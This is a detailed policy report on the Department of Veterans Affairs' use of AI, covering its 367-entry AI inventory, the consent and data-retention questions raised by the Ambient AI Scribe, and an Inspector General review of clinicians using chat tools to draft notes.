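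For benefit claims, this reply is mostly convincing. VA must explain its decision in a letter, and a veteran can often spot a mistake there. If the letter overlooks a diagnosis, the veteran can send in the medical record without knowing why VA missed it. But notice could still help, because a veteran who knew that software had searched the file might check whether it had missed a scanned page. If people reported such errors as possible software faults, VA could also trace similar ones across other claims more easily.

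The reply is weaker in health care, where AI often affects people without producing a decision they can see. VHA has a process for disputes over treatment, but a patient whom the suicide-risk model fails to flag gets no letter and has nothing obvious to appeal. A patient may also not realise that software caused an error in a clinical note. These patients may need to know about the AI before they can recognise that something has gone wrong.

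Like its predecessor, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 lists among the sources of risk the use of AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible. Telling people about the AI would correct that expectation, but agencies no longer have to do so. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a veteran probably could not sue to enforce even the remaining safeguards.

### What other laws require

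The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to publish AI inventories, which probably helps explain why the inventory survived the change in policy. The general duties to notify individuals and offer opt-outs came from an OMB memorandum, so OMB could end them with another memorandum.

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires VA, when it asks people for personal information to keep in its records, to explain why it wants the information and how it may use it. VA must also publish descriptions of its record systems, and veterans can ask to see and correct their own records. The required notices cover the data and its purposes, so VA can generally comply without telling a veteran that AI analysed the data. A veteran could ask VA to correct an error in an AI-drafted note, but the Act does not require VA to label the note as AI-drafted.

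The Act's rules on computer matching are its closest parallel to M-24-10's notice of adverse decisions. In computer matching, agencies compare databases to check things such as eligibility for benefits. Before an agency cuts someone's benefits because of a match, it must generally verify the information, notify the person and give them a chance to contest it. The rules apply to the matching of records, whether or not the agency uses AI.

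On 26 March 2026, eight days before the compliance deadline, GAO reported that OMB's AI guidance did not fully address the major privacy risks of AI, such as the exposure of personal information in raw data. GAO's expert panel had identified ten challenges in protecting privacy. HSToday, a homeland security news outlet, reported that the guidance addressed two of them, workforce skills and the ability to expand AI with privacy protections, but did not fully address the other eight. GAO recommended that OMB give agencies more direction. Better protection of veterans' data would be valuable, but it would not in itself tell them when VA uses AI.

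VA's informed-consent regulation applies to treatments and procedures. A clinician must explain the proposed treatment, its expected benefits and foreseeable risks, the alternatives and what is likely to happen without it. A patient must agree to a colonoscopy, for example, but the regulation does not clearly require the clinician to mention that software will help look for growths. A clinician must also tell the patient if a treatment is novel or unorthodox, which might cover some experimental uses of AI. The regulation is a poor fit for a risk score that VA calculates from existing records, because the calculation is not a treatment. Recording a patient raises separate consent questions.

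State laws on AI disclosure do not fill these gaps in VA's own hospitals and clinics. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, states cannot regulate a federal agency's operations unless Congress clearly allows it. Since January 2025, for example, California has required health providers that use generative AI to write messages to patients about clinical information to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed provider has reviewed are exempt. The law does not bind VA clinics in California, but it generally binds private clinics there, even when VA pays for a veteran's care.

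## January 2026: what the inventory of 367 uses shows

Federal policy no longer requires individual notice, so the AI inventory is now the main place where VA must tell the public about its AI. An executive order of December 2020 first required agencies to publish these inventories, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the administration moved the deadline for the 2025 edition from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026 because of a 43-day government shutdown. VA had reported its 367 entries in December, about a month before the public first saw them.

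### How the list grew

| Edition | Entries | In operation | Labelled as needing extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over 100 by VA's account, 40 by GAO's | 40 | No label required |
| 2024 | 227, or 229 with VA OIG's two | 130 | 145 |
| 2025 | 367 | 138 | 215 |

Thomas gave Congress the figures 40, 229 and 367 for the three years, but the first is probably not comparable with the other two. Worthington (2024) testified in *Artificial Intelligence at VA* that the 2023 inventory tracked over 100 uses, 40 of them operational. Nextgov also reported that the 2024 list had 100 more entries than the one before, which would put the 2023 total at about 127. GAO worked from the inventories that agencies had submitted to OMB, so perhaps VA submitted only its operational uses in 2023. If so, the list roughly tripled in two years, rather than growing ninefold as Thomas's figures suggest.

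The two totals for 2024 are easier to reconcile. VA's own list had 227 entries, and OMB added two from VA OIG.

Some of the growth came from better record-keeping. For the 2024 edition, the Department of Veterans Affairs introduced intake forms, automated data handling and held office hours for staff. OMB also tells agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they are unsure whether to report something. NASA's list grew from 18 entries to 425 in a year, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use of AI had not changed much. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) attributes the growth across government to both clearer instructions and real expansion. Both probably contributed at VA too.

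The early lists were also unreliable. In December 2023 GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that reported any AI. VA had left out some required details and entered others incorrectly. It agreed to fix this and sent GAO its 2023 edition the following June, but GAO found gaps in that edition too. GAO's recommendation that VA correct its inventory was still open when GAO testified in September 2025. GAO has since accepted the 2025 edition as complete, which is good evidence that VA filled in the form, but not that its answers are right.

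### How many of the 367 are in use

MeriTalk published the full breakdown by stage. The definitions are OMB's.

| Stage | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | The agency is using the AI or has authorised its use | 138 | 38% |
| Pilot | The agency is trying it out on a limited scale | 21 | 6% |
| Pre-deployment | The AI is in development or acquisition | 136 | 37% |
| Retired | The agency listed it the year before and has since discontinued it | 72 | 20% |

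VA was therefore using 159 of the 367 in some form, less than half the number in the Military Times headline. GovCIO Media's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise* also called all 367 "active". A reader of the list could easily make the same mistake. For example, one entry describes a clinical AI agent for VA's new electronic health record system that would reduce the time clinicians spend on documentation during a visit. Nextgov/FCW reported that the agent was still in pre-deployment.

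The number of deployed uses rose by only eight, or about 6%, while the whole inventory grew by about 60%, from 227 uses to 367. The comparison is not exact, because the 2024 edition used the phrase "operation and maintenance" instead of "deployed". VA also retired almost a third of the uses it had listed in 2024, so the small net increase could include a lot of turnover. But most of the 367 were plans or discontinued projects, so the growth of the inventory is a poor guide to how much more AI veterans encountered.

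Counting entries can also understate AI's reach. VA GPT is one entry, but it had over 95,000 users by VA's figures. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively, including transcribing virtual meetings and writing first drafts of documents. Military Times reported that more than 50,000 VA staff use commercial products such as Copilot Chat, Teams Premium and Grammarly. A veteran could often deal with AI-assisted paperwork even though VA has far fewer than 367 systems running.

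Most of the AI in use is medical. Of the 159 deployed and piloted uses, MeriTalk counted 107 in health and medicine. The other 52 cover work such as benefits, customer service, information technology and finance. Brookings found 166 health and medical entries in the whole list, so only 59 of the 208 planned or retired uses carry that label. This lower share may partly reflect missing data, since FedScoop found that agencies across government had left the category blank for many entries. Still, if each tool is counted equally, a veteran is more likely to encounter one of the listed tools in a clinic than in a benefits claim.

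### The high-impact entries

VA labelled 215 entries high-impact, but fewer than half of those were deployed. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* counted 90 deployed high-impact uses in an updated inventory that VA posted around the April 2026 deadline. VA had moved four others from deployed back to pre-deployment or into retirement, so the January list had 94 if nothing else changed. That would be about two-thirds of everything VA had deployed.

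Brookings put the federal total at 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3% of the 3,611 that agencies reported. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data file, has the same total and the same 215 for VA. (Its table of agencies adds up to 443, so it seems to omit two.) OMB's file labels another 110 uses "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact", so anyone who repeats the count by searching for "high-impact" would wrongly include these and get 555.

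VA accounts for 48% of the 445 high-impact uses, so FedScoop's statement that it has the majority is slightly too strong. Nextgov made a similar claim about the 2024 inventories, that VA had more of the covered AI than every other agency combined, but this went out of date within weeks. Nextgov used an early total of 1,757 uses, in which the Department of Homeland Security came second with 34 covered uses. By 23 January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had grown to 2,133 uses and included 124 covered uses at the Department of Justice, which made VA's 145 only 41% of the covered uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported 105% growth in federal AI use and FedScoop reported about 70% because they also used different baselines.

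Agencies decide for themselves which uses to label high-impact, and their decisions vary widely. The Department of Health and Human Services gave the label to two of its 447 uses, which FedScoop found hard to reconcile with the department's public health mission. VA gave it to 59% of its entries. VA's large share of the high-impact total does not necessarily mean that its AI is riskier than other agencies', since VA may simply be more willing to label a medical tool high-impact. But VA's labeling also has limits, because it does not cover the chat tools that VA OIG reviewed.

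VA's January release also lacked answers to OMB's nine questions about safeguards for deployed high-impact AI, which VA added in an updated version. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that VA's 2025 entries had less detail on protecting veterans than its 2024 entries. She was commenting on OMB's combined file, which probably did not include the update. AI Analytics found only 45 high-impact uses in that file, across the whole government, with completed pre-deployment testing. VA alone had 90 high-impact uses deployed and said it had complied with OMB's requirements.

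AI Analytics reports that only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses have an established appeal process. The 445 also include many uses that agencies have not deployed, and agencies do not have to answer the safeguard questions about those. The figure therefore doesn't show how many deployed uses lack an appeal process.

### What an entry contains

VA's AI-assisted colonoscopy device is one of the deployed high-impact uses. OMB's form has 23 general fields, not all of which apply to every tool, followed by the nine fields on safeguards.

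The first group of fields gives the tool's name, the agency and the part of the agency responsible, a contact address, the stage of development, the topic and whether the use is high-impact. A veteran could learn from these that VA has a device of this kind, that it is in regular use and that VA considers its effects significant.

The agency then explains in its own words what problem the AI should solve, what benefits it expects and what the system produces. For the colonoscopy device, VA reports an absolute increase in adenoma detection of about 4% alongside the 21% increase in the odds. The two figures are compatible, since raising detection from 30% of colonoscopies to about 34%, for example, increases the odds by roughly a fifth. The 4% figure is easier for a patient to use because it means doctors find adenomas in about four more of every hundred colonoscopies.

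Other fields cover the start date, the supplier, the data that developers used for training or testing, and whether the system involves personal information. The agency must also state which demographic characteristics, if any, the model uses as inputs, and link to a privacy assessment if one is public. This is probably the most useful part of the form for someone worried about how VA uses medical data.

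The nine safeguard questions follow OMB's minimum practices. Seven are multiple choice, one calls for a description of the AI's potential impacts, and the last is a checklist of ways the agency has consulted users and the public. VA answered all nine for the colonoscopy device, but a "yes" on testing does not include the test results.

The veteran would still have to ask the clinic whether a doctor had used the device in their own colonoscopy. The form has no field for the hospital, and its "bureau" field refers to a body the size of VHA. Worthington testified in February 2024 that VA had deployed GI Genius, a device of this type, at 106 facilities, but did not name them.

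OMB does not ask agencies for an error rate, but they can volunteer one, as VA did when it reported 98.12% accuracy for its toxic-exposure form tool. The detection figures for the colonoscopy device are helpful, but they do not show how often it flags harmless tissue or misses a growth. The inventory also has no field for whether patients are told about a tool, so the colonoscopy entry does not show whether VA tells them about the device.

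The descriptions can still help check what VA says elsewhere. For example, Slaven's "automation, not AI" answer about disability claims is hard to reconcile with the entry for Automated Decision Support. In that entry, according to Nextgov/FCW, VA says the tool uses machine learning to automate some of the work of "retrieving information".

### Retired tools and the paper trail

In June 2026 Slaven told Military Times that VA continuously monitors its deployed high-impact AI and that "any use case that cannot be brought into compliance is discontinued". The four uses that VA pulled back around the April deadline fit this account, although FedScoop did not report why VA pulled them back.

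VA had already retired 72 uses by January, and the inventory doesn't include the reasons. VA may have found some of them unsafe or inaccurate, replaced them with something better, run out of money or lost interest. The reason would matter to a veteran whose care had involved one of the tools.

One of the 72 was the Machine Algorithm for Report Surveillance (MARS), which VA designed to sort technical incident reports about the new health record system and flag those that might affect patient safety. In the 2024 inventory, VA listed MARS as "initiated" and warned that checking the reports by hand would become less feasible as more hospitals adopted the record system. A year later it listed MARS as retired, while preparing to bring the record system to 13 more facilities. VA may have had a good reason, but the inventory doesn't give one. Some of the retired projects, such as MARS, may never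 have reached staff as working tools.

GAO officials told Military Times that oversight depends on "a paper trail that an independent third party can follow". They want agencies to track measures such as error rates, and to decide in advance what result would lead them to correct or retire a system. Chris Macinkowicz of the Veterans of Foreign Wars, a large veterans' organisation, similarly wants VA to check that its tools are still accurate "a month down, six months down, a year down".

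The public inventory does not meet GAO's standard because it mostly offers assertions without evidence. Readers learn that a monitoring process exists but not what the monitoring found. VA could still meet the standard without publishing much more, because an auditor with access to internal files can serve as the independent third party. VA's impact assessments may contain the test results and the reasons for retiring a tool. Publishing all the assessments would take a lot of work, and some may include suppliers' confidential information. But adding a sentence on why VA retired each tool would take little work and would let the public distinguish a safety problem from a change of plan.

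OMB's rules also make it harder to follow a tool from one year to the next. Agencies can remove the identification numbers from their public lists, and Brookings notes that entries are difficult to match without them when a name changes. An agency has to list a retired use only once, in the edition after it was last in operation, so VA can leave all 72 retired uses out of its next inventory.

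## October 2025 to late 2026: the AI note-taker in medical appointments

Clinicians are supposed to ask veterans about Ambient AI Scribe in person, unlike most of the tools in VA's inventory. VA began piloting the scribe in October 2025, when similar tools were already spreading through other US hospitals. A task force had predicted in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) that these "ambient scribes" would become one of the fastest-adopted technologies in health care history.

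Two of the former VA clinicians in the Military Times article described problems that such a tool might solve. Charles Faulk, the physician, estimated that the burden of writing notes at VA had "probably tripled in the past quarter century". Helen Cooper, the nurse, said that VA doctors often fail to record what veterans tell them, and preferred AI to overworked staff "filling our charts with absolute nonsense".

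### From microphone to signed note

The clinician starts the recording from the patient's electronic health record, so nobody has to type in the patient's details. VA's *Ambient Scribe Enterprise IDIQ* (2025), a request for information from possible suppliers, describes software that would run on government equipment or on clinicians' own devices under VA management. The software would have to work with poor wireless signals and in rooms of different sizes.

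The software then separates the speakers and transcribes what they say. Separating them matters because veterans often bring a spouse or caregiver to appointments. If a veteran's wife mentions her own chest pain, for example, it should not be recorded as his symptom.

Next, a generative model picks out the medical content, such as symptoms, diagnoses, medications and treatment plans, and writes a draft note in sections. VA wanted the software to produce the draft within two minutes and insert it into the record without copying and pasting. The draft becomes part of the veteran's permanent record only after the clinician reads, corrects and signs it.

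The clinician's review is the main protection against errors, but clinicians will probably notice an invented symptom, which they can read in the note, more easily than a missing one. To notice a missing symptom, they have to remember that the veteran mentioned it, perhaps after seeing several more patients.

Some versions do more than write notes. In ABC15's *VA tests AI program at Prescott clinic*, Caroline Zhang, chief executive of the supplier Knowtex, said its software also generates medical codes and orders. Donna Hill, who directs AI operations in VA's digital health office, said the pilot did not include AI-driven clinical decisions. But Govly's *VA Solicitation for Enterprise Ambient Scribe AI SaaS Solutions* (2026) reports that VA's later request for bids listed clinical decision support among the functions covered by the licence price. If VA switched such functions on, clinicians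 would need to explain the tool differently, because a veteran who agrees to a note-taker has not necessarily agreed to software that helps choose a treatment.

VA classified the scribe as rights-impacting and safety-impacting in 2024 and as high-impact in 2025, according to the VA Office of Inspector General. VA therefore applies the minimum practices to the scribe, which it had not done for the chat tools that staff also use to draft notes.

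### From ten hospitals to a national contract

VA found its suppliers partly through a competition it launched in 2023. Abridge was one of two winners and Knowtex was a finalist, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*. In July 2024 VA announced plans to give pilot contracts to Abridge and to Nuance, a Microsoft company, but Knowtex later replaced Nuance. Abridge's contract, from June 2025, was worth up to $5,369,500, according to OrangeSlices AI's *VA Digital Health Office inks contract for AI-enabled COTS Scribe Solution* (2025).

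The pilot began in October 2025 at ten medical centres, ExecutiveBiz reported. GovCIO Media's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities* reports that Worthington told Congress the department was using structured pilots to decide what to buy. He did not want "every medical center buying its own version of the same product".

Many more hospitals followed in 2026, often starting with primary care. The Orlando VA Health Care System (2026) announced the tool in January for selected appointments. Montana VA planned to start with a limited group of primary care staff on 2 March. The Las Vegas hospitals introduced the tool the next day in *Transforming care through conversation VA’s Ambient AI Scribe initiative* (VA Southern Nevada Healthcare System, 2026). Primary care in Providence was due to follow on 24 March (Charon, 2026). VA also hired the software companies Rise8 and Thoughtworks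 to expand the tool from the ten pilot sites to more than 130 medical centres.

The number of appointments the tool has recorded is unclear. In mid-December 2025, the Military.com article *VA Doctors Can Finally Look You in the Eye* (2025) put the pilot at more than 800,000 veterans over six months, which is inconsistent with an October launch. Abridge gave a much lower figure of about 400,000 recorded visits by late June 2026 in a sponsored Becker's Hospital Review article, *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026). If Abridge is right, its software recorded roughly 1% of VA's direct-care appointments in the first half of 2026, not counting those recorded by Knowtex.

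By September 2026 the tool had spread well beyond the first ten sites but was not yet everywhere. In August Knowtex (2026) announced a white paper on the "national deployment" of ambient AI at VA. On 14 September Robles reported that VA was seeking an enterprise contract, which hospitals across the department can use. Eight days later Pennic (2026) reported that Abridge had won a place on a $775.7 million VA enterprise contract.

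The contract runs for five years and has a ceiling of $775.72 million across the suppliers. VA does not have to spend that much, because its request for bids set no minimum order. The request allowed for up to 4.7 million user-months, enough for about 78,000 clinicians for five years at an average of up to $165 a month each. Abridge said its software was already running at more than 75 VA medical centres, out of 170 by Pennic's count. The software covered primary care, twelve specialties and the regional hubs that provide telehealth.

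Medical centres and regional networks place their own orders under the contract, so VA may end up using several companies' scribes at once, despite Worthington's wish to avoid duplication. A veteran who wants to know how the software handles recordings might first have to find out which company supplied it.

### Time saved, accuracy and satisfaction

VA's public figures on time savings differ widely. According to Military.com, work that used to take clinicians 15 to 30 minutes of typing after each visit "now happens automatically", but this leaves out the time they spend checking the draft. In its Las Vegas announcement, VA cited an average saving of two minutes per appointment, a figure that seems to come from health systems outside VA. For a clinician with 15 appointments a day, that would save half an hour, which is worthwhile but much less than the Military.com article suggests.

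Hill told ABC15 that VA was still analysing the effect on workload and costs, but said, "We know it reduces the burnout for our providers." The Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reported that several trials elsewhere have found that AI scribes ease the burden of documentation and reduce doctors' stress and burnout. VA's clinicians probably benefit too, though how much is unclear. The same article reported that there was little research on how the tools affect patients' care.

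The Las Vegas announcement also cited a 17% increase in "documentation output" as a benefit. If this means longer notes, they may include more of what patients say, but the next clinician may not have time to read them in full.

Hill was too optimistic about accuracy when she told ABC15 that with a transcript and a summary, "everything that should be in that record is in that record". A microphone cannot pick up a rash or a swollen joint unless somebody mentions it, and the drafting model can leave out things that people did say. The VA Office of Inspector General cited a study of AI-drafted clinical documentation in which the software made things up at a rate of 1.5% and omitted relevant information at a rate of 3.5%. The researchers classed 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions as major, so major inventions (0.7%) and major omissions (0.6%) were about equally common.

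These numbers are a reason for careful review, but the study did not test Abridge's or Knowtex's software at VA. In announcements to veterans, VA hospitals called the notes accurate but gave no error rate. VA could publish an error rate for each supplier and how often clinicians miss the errors.

Patients can help check the notes. *Doctors increasingly see AI scribes in a positive light, but hiccups persist* (Andrews, 2026) describes a check-up in Pennsylvania at which the doctor showed the patient the AI summary before she left. Patients who see the note that soon can correct it while they and the doctor still remember the conversation. VA patients can ask for corrections later, but they would first have to read the note and notice the mistake.

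The evidence on veterans' satisfaction comes mostly from VA. In a survey of 75 veterans, 71% had no concerns about the technology, and those who did were mainly worried about privacy. Even if VA chose the 75 at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. Having no concerns is also different from being satisfied. Some veterans did tell VA that they liked talking with someone who was not typing, which is a plausible benefit because doctors who type during appointments often face the screen instead of the patient.

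In an earlier interview for MeriTalk's *VA Working to Reduce Administrative Burden With AI Pilots*, a VA official named Yuen said many veterans were "very skeptical" about having their visits recorded. Veterans may have become more comfortable since then, or those VA surveyed may have been more open to the idea. VA could find out more by publishing how many veterans decline to be recorded at each hospital.

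### What counts as agreement

VA representatives have described the choice in different ways. The last column of the table is an inference from their wording. The Minneapolis entry comes from Bayer, a physician there, in *Minneapolis VA Healthcare System introduces new AI technology*.

| Source | How it describes the choice | If the veteran says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer | At each visit, the clinician asks for permission before turning the tool on | The tool stays off |
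| VA Southern Nevada Healthcare System, press release | VA records "with the Veteran’s verbal consent" | The tool stays off |
| VA, web notice for the same hospitals | "You may opt out at any time" | Unclear |
| Charon, Providence | Participation is optional, and opting out does not affect care | Unclear |
| Montana VA | Veterans can decline | Unclear |
| Orlando VA Health Care System | Staff tell veterans when the tool is in use, and veterans may decline | The tool probably runs |
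| Quinn Slaven, in Military Times | The provider asks, then uses the tool if the veteran "chooses not to opt out" | The tool may run |

The Las Vegas hospitals appear twice because their press release and their web notice differ. The web notice's opt-out sentence also appears in VA's general announcement of the tool, so the notice probably came from a shared template. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a veteran could agree at the start and change their mind later. But someone who read only the web notice would not know that the clinician needs the veteran's agreement first.

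A binding rule is most likely to be in VHA Directive 1078, which covers privacy in photographs, video and audio recordings and was on VHA's list of directives in 2022. The announcements in the table don't mention the directive or explain what a clinician should do when a patient gives no answer, so veterans can't tell from them whether silence counts as agreement. VA has told some veterans that it records only with verbal consent, so clinicians should treat silence as a no.

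A direct question will usually get an answer, so the wording may make little difference at most appointments. The wording matters more when, for example, a veteran has dementia and a daughter does most of the talking. The tool would record her too. The Las Vegas press release says that the software captures caregivers' voices, but it mentions only the veteran's consent.

VA knew before the launch that consent would be difficult. Carolyn Clancy, then a senior VHA official, told a conference in 2025 that there had been "a lot of sensitive policy issues in terms of informed consent", Fierce Healthcare reported. OMB's remaining expectation about opting in and out applies only to pilots. Once the scribe moves out of the pilot stage, VA's promise to ask for consent will therefore depend mainly on its own policy and on any law on recording conversations.

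Clinics outside VA have clearer consent guidance to follow. In CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for California physicians, the clinician explains the recording, says that refusing will not affect the patient's care, and asks directly for permission to use the scribe at that appointment. After a yes, the clinician writes in the chart that the patient consented before the recording began. This takes a few seconds and provides evidence if the patient later disputes having consented. VA could adopt the same script nationally so that veterans hear the same explanation at every hospital.

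### The two veterans' accounts

Markus Williams, the Navy veteran who declined the note-taker, told Military Times that he was not comfortable with it and did not really know how VA was using it. The nurse had asked whether he was "cool with" it and, he said, "didn't seem too happy" with his answer.

In his account, unlike Slaven's, a nurse asked him rather than the provider, and he still did not understand what the tool would do. He may have refused before anyone had a chance to explain, and he may have misread the nurse's reaction. But veterans often depend on the same clinic for years, and some will agree to a recording they do not want if they expect a refusal to annoy the staff. VA's assurance that opting out does not affect care is more convincing when the person asking accepts a refusal cheerfully.

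Tim King, the Army veteran who said nobody had asked him, did not intend to agree either. Probably nobody asked because his clinicians were not using the tool, since Abridge's figures imply that its software was recording only a small share of appointments in mid-2026. A clinician could instead have recorded him without permission, but nothing he said suggests this.

King is uncertain partly because of how he heard about the tool. An email sent to veterans before their clinicians have the tool will leave many wondering whether they missed a question. VA could avoid this by naming the clinics that use it. Clinicians who have the tool but decide not to use it could also say that they are not recording.

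### Who keeps the recording

Bayer told Minneapolis veterans that VA automatically deletes the audio after 30 days. VA officials told ABC15 that the department typically keeps recordings for no more than 30 days, to allow for follow-up requests. This is within the normal range for such tools. The Oman Observer reported that UCLA Health keeps the files for 14 days and Microsoft keeps recordings from its own scribe for up to 90.

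VA has been less clear about the transcript, which contains nearly all the private information in the recording. ABC15 reported that Abridge's software at the Prescott clinic produces raw transcripts as well as summaries. Reba Schenk, a vice president at Abridge, said that after the company has supported the visit "the data goes away", but gave no time limit. A veteran might reasonably assume that VA deletes the transcript along with the audio, so VA should say whether it does.

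Accounts also differ on where VA stores the recordings. Military.com reported that they stay in VA systems and that VA does not share them with third parties. According to Pennic, however, Abridge processes veterans' health information in dedicated commercial cloud environments, under a security authorisation from VA. Both can be accurate if "VA systems" includes a cloud service that VA has approved and "third parties" excludes its contractors. But a veteran could easily take Military.com's account to mean that no outside company handles the audio, when one does.

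Contractors have to meet VA's security rules. Worthington told Congress that AI systems need the same authority to operate as any other VA system before the department puts veterans' data into them. This requirement reduces the risk of a leak but does not determine what a supplier may do with data it lawfully receives.

Suppliers have a strong interest in recordings of real appointments, which can help them improve their products. Abridge, for example, has a proprietary data set derived from more than 1.5 million medical encounters, Fierce Healthcare reported. Military.com reported that VA's recordings are not used to train commercial AI models, and the Orlando hospitals promised to use the information "solely for the purpose of supporting clinical documentation". But Govly's summary of the 2026 request for bids includes "model fine-tuning with VA data", which means training an existing model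 further on that data.

These statements do not necessarily conflict. A supplier could fine-tune a separate version for VA, to match how VA's specialists write, and never use the data in products it sells to other hospitals. It could also use templates or signed notes instead of recordings. But given the request for bids, "VA does not reuse your data" is too simple an answer. Veterans would need to know which data suppliers can use, whether VA removes names first, and whether a supplier must delete the resulting model when its contract ends.

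VA does not appear to have published a privacy impact assessment for Ambient AI Scribe. In these assessments, agencies explain what personal information a system collects, why they need it, who can see it and how long they keep it.

### Whether patients can hear the recording

A veteran who thinks a note is wrong might want the audio as evidence. In 2026 a Washington State judge ruled that patients do not have a right to such recordings. The American Medical Association (AMA) described the ruling as one of the first in the country and said the judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material, similar to handwritten notes.

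The comparison has some merit. A doctor may jot down a few words during a visit and throw them away after writing the formal note, and the scribe's audio has a similar purpose. If clinics had to supply recordings on request, they might keep the audio longer, which would increase the harm from a data breach. But unlike jottings, which contain only what the doctor chose to write down, a recording includes the patient's own words, so it can show that the doctor or the software left something out.

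The ruling does not settle the matter for VA, which is a federal agency subject to the Privacy Act. The Act gives people a right of access to records that an agency retrieves by their name or another identifier, and it can also cover records that a contractor manages for the agency. A veteran could argue that an audio file linked to their health record qualifies, while VA could argue, as the Washington judge did, that the file is only a temporary aid to writing the note. The veteran would also have to request the audio quickly, because VA may delete it before they have read the note.

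## 2023 to 2026: chat tools that leave no trace in the medical record

A veteran who declines Ambient AI Scribe may still have a note drafted with AI. Clinicians can also draft notes with VA GPT, which VA built, or Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, including after the visit. VA does not apply the scribe's high-impact safeguards to these chat tools and cannot later identify which notes clinicians used them to write.

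In July 2023 VA's technology office and the National AI Institute, a small VHA team, warned that generative AI brought "new risks and unknown consequences" for veterans' privacy and safety. VA does not allow staff to enter patient data into public chatbots, so approving its own tools gave them a safer option. By September 2025 every VA employee had access to an approved tool.

### Pasting a record into a chat tool

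The clinician pastes in clinical information, such as test results or rough notes from the visit, or uploads documents. In late 2025, VA GPT accepted up to 20 PDF files at a time and Copilot Chat accepted three files a day, according to *Intro to genAI and Prompt Engineering* (2025), a VA Library Network training presentation for staff. The clinician then types an instruction, called a prompt, such as a request for a visit note or a summary of the patient's care. The tool writes a response based on the material, and the clinician can copy it into the patient's record.

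VA GPT can also draw on its training data, which ended in October 2023, so a clinician who asked it about treatment guidelines in late 2025 could have received advice two years out of date. Neither VA GPT nor Copilot Chat could search the web then, although VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can.

VA can test Ambient AI Scribe on its one main task. With a chat tool, each clinician decides what to paste in and how to word the prompt. If a clinician forgets to include the medication list, the summary may leave out the patient's medications.

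Worthington, then VA's chief AI officer, told Congress that VA GPT helped with "basic administrative tasks" such as drafting emails and summarising documents. The written testimony, in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also cited a survey in which users reported saving an average of 2.5 hours a week. In its AI strategy, the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) put the cost at $1.25 per user per month, which is very cheap for what the tool does, even if users overestimated the time they saved.

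The description "basic administrative tasks" left out clinical use. The VA Office of Inspector General found that VA's AI teams were supporting clinical use with tip sheets, presentations and instructions for using VA GPT to write clinical documentation. One VA AI leader told the inspectors that the two tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

### What the inspectors found

The inspectors began their review on 14 October 2025 and were worried enough to issue a warning before they finished. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memorandum published on 15 January, reported that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Worthington and the acting director of the National AI Institute, which had three staff, were driving VHA's AI work through an informal collaboration. Their teams had not coordinated with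 VHA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chat tools for clinical use.

The memorandum was a warning about missing safeguards and, as the military news site Task & Purpose pointed out, did not include specific cases in which AI had put a patient at risk. Still, it contradicted VA's 2024 plan for complying with OMB's policy. In that plan, VA said that VHA's patient safety systems applied to AI and ensured that staff identified and fixed problems quickly.

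For the full report in June, the inspectors tried to find out how widely clinicians used the chat tools, but VA had no way to measure this. The best evidence came from an application two VHA employees had built for colleagues to share prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical. Of those, 56 were for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarising patient care and six for other purposes.

These numbers show that VA staff use the tools for clinical notes, but not how often. Staff chose which prompts to share, and a shared prompt could have produced one note or thousands.

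Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chat tools. The Bureaucracy Times blog post *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) suggests that the outlets had added together the active users of two online discussion sites about AI, which had 10,997 and 4,835 over 90 days. This explanation is probably right. The total is a poor guide to clinical use because some people may have visited both sites, many may not have been clinicians, and clinicians could use the tools without visiting either site.

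### No mention of AI in the safety reports

VHA staff report medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which they share with the Department of Defense's Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none.

This offers limited reassurance because staff had no AI category to choose when they filed a report. The National Center for Patient Safety's AI lead told the inspectors that a patient safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never identify a chat tool's role. For example, if a summary left out an allergy and the patient then received the wrong drug, the manager could reasonably report a medication error. The manager might not know that AI had written the summary, because nothing in the record would show it.

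The lack of reports in the search results is also weak evidence of safety. The search covered every kind of AI, and VA had well over a hundred AI uses deployed, including colonoscopy devices at many of its hospitals. It is much more likely that staff did not record AI's role than that no AI tool had ever contributed to an error or a near miss. The lack of reports doesn't show that the chat tools have harmed anyone, either, and VA does not have the information to tell whether they have.

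The patient safety centre noticed the gap before the inspectors published anything. In 2025 it asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the system's list of causes, but no formal decision followed. Its AI lead said about tracking AI's role in incidents, "It’s very tricky. We don’t have the best answer yet."

### VA's case for lighter oversight

VA's AI leaders emphasised that each user was responsible for checking the results. They also compared the chat tools with search engines, a comparison the inspectors rejected. It fits poorly, even with web search added to Copilot Chat, because most of the clinical prompts in the sample were for drafting notes, which people don't do with a search engine. The comparison has some merit when a clinician looks up a fact.

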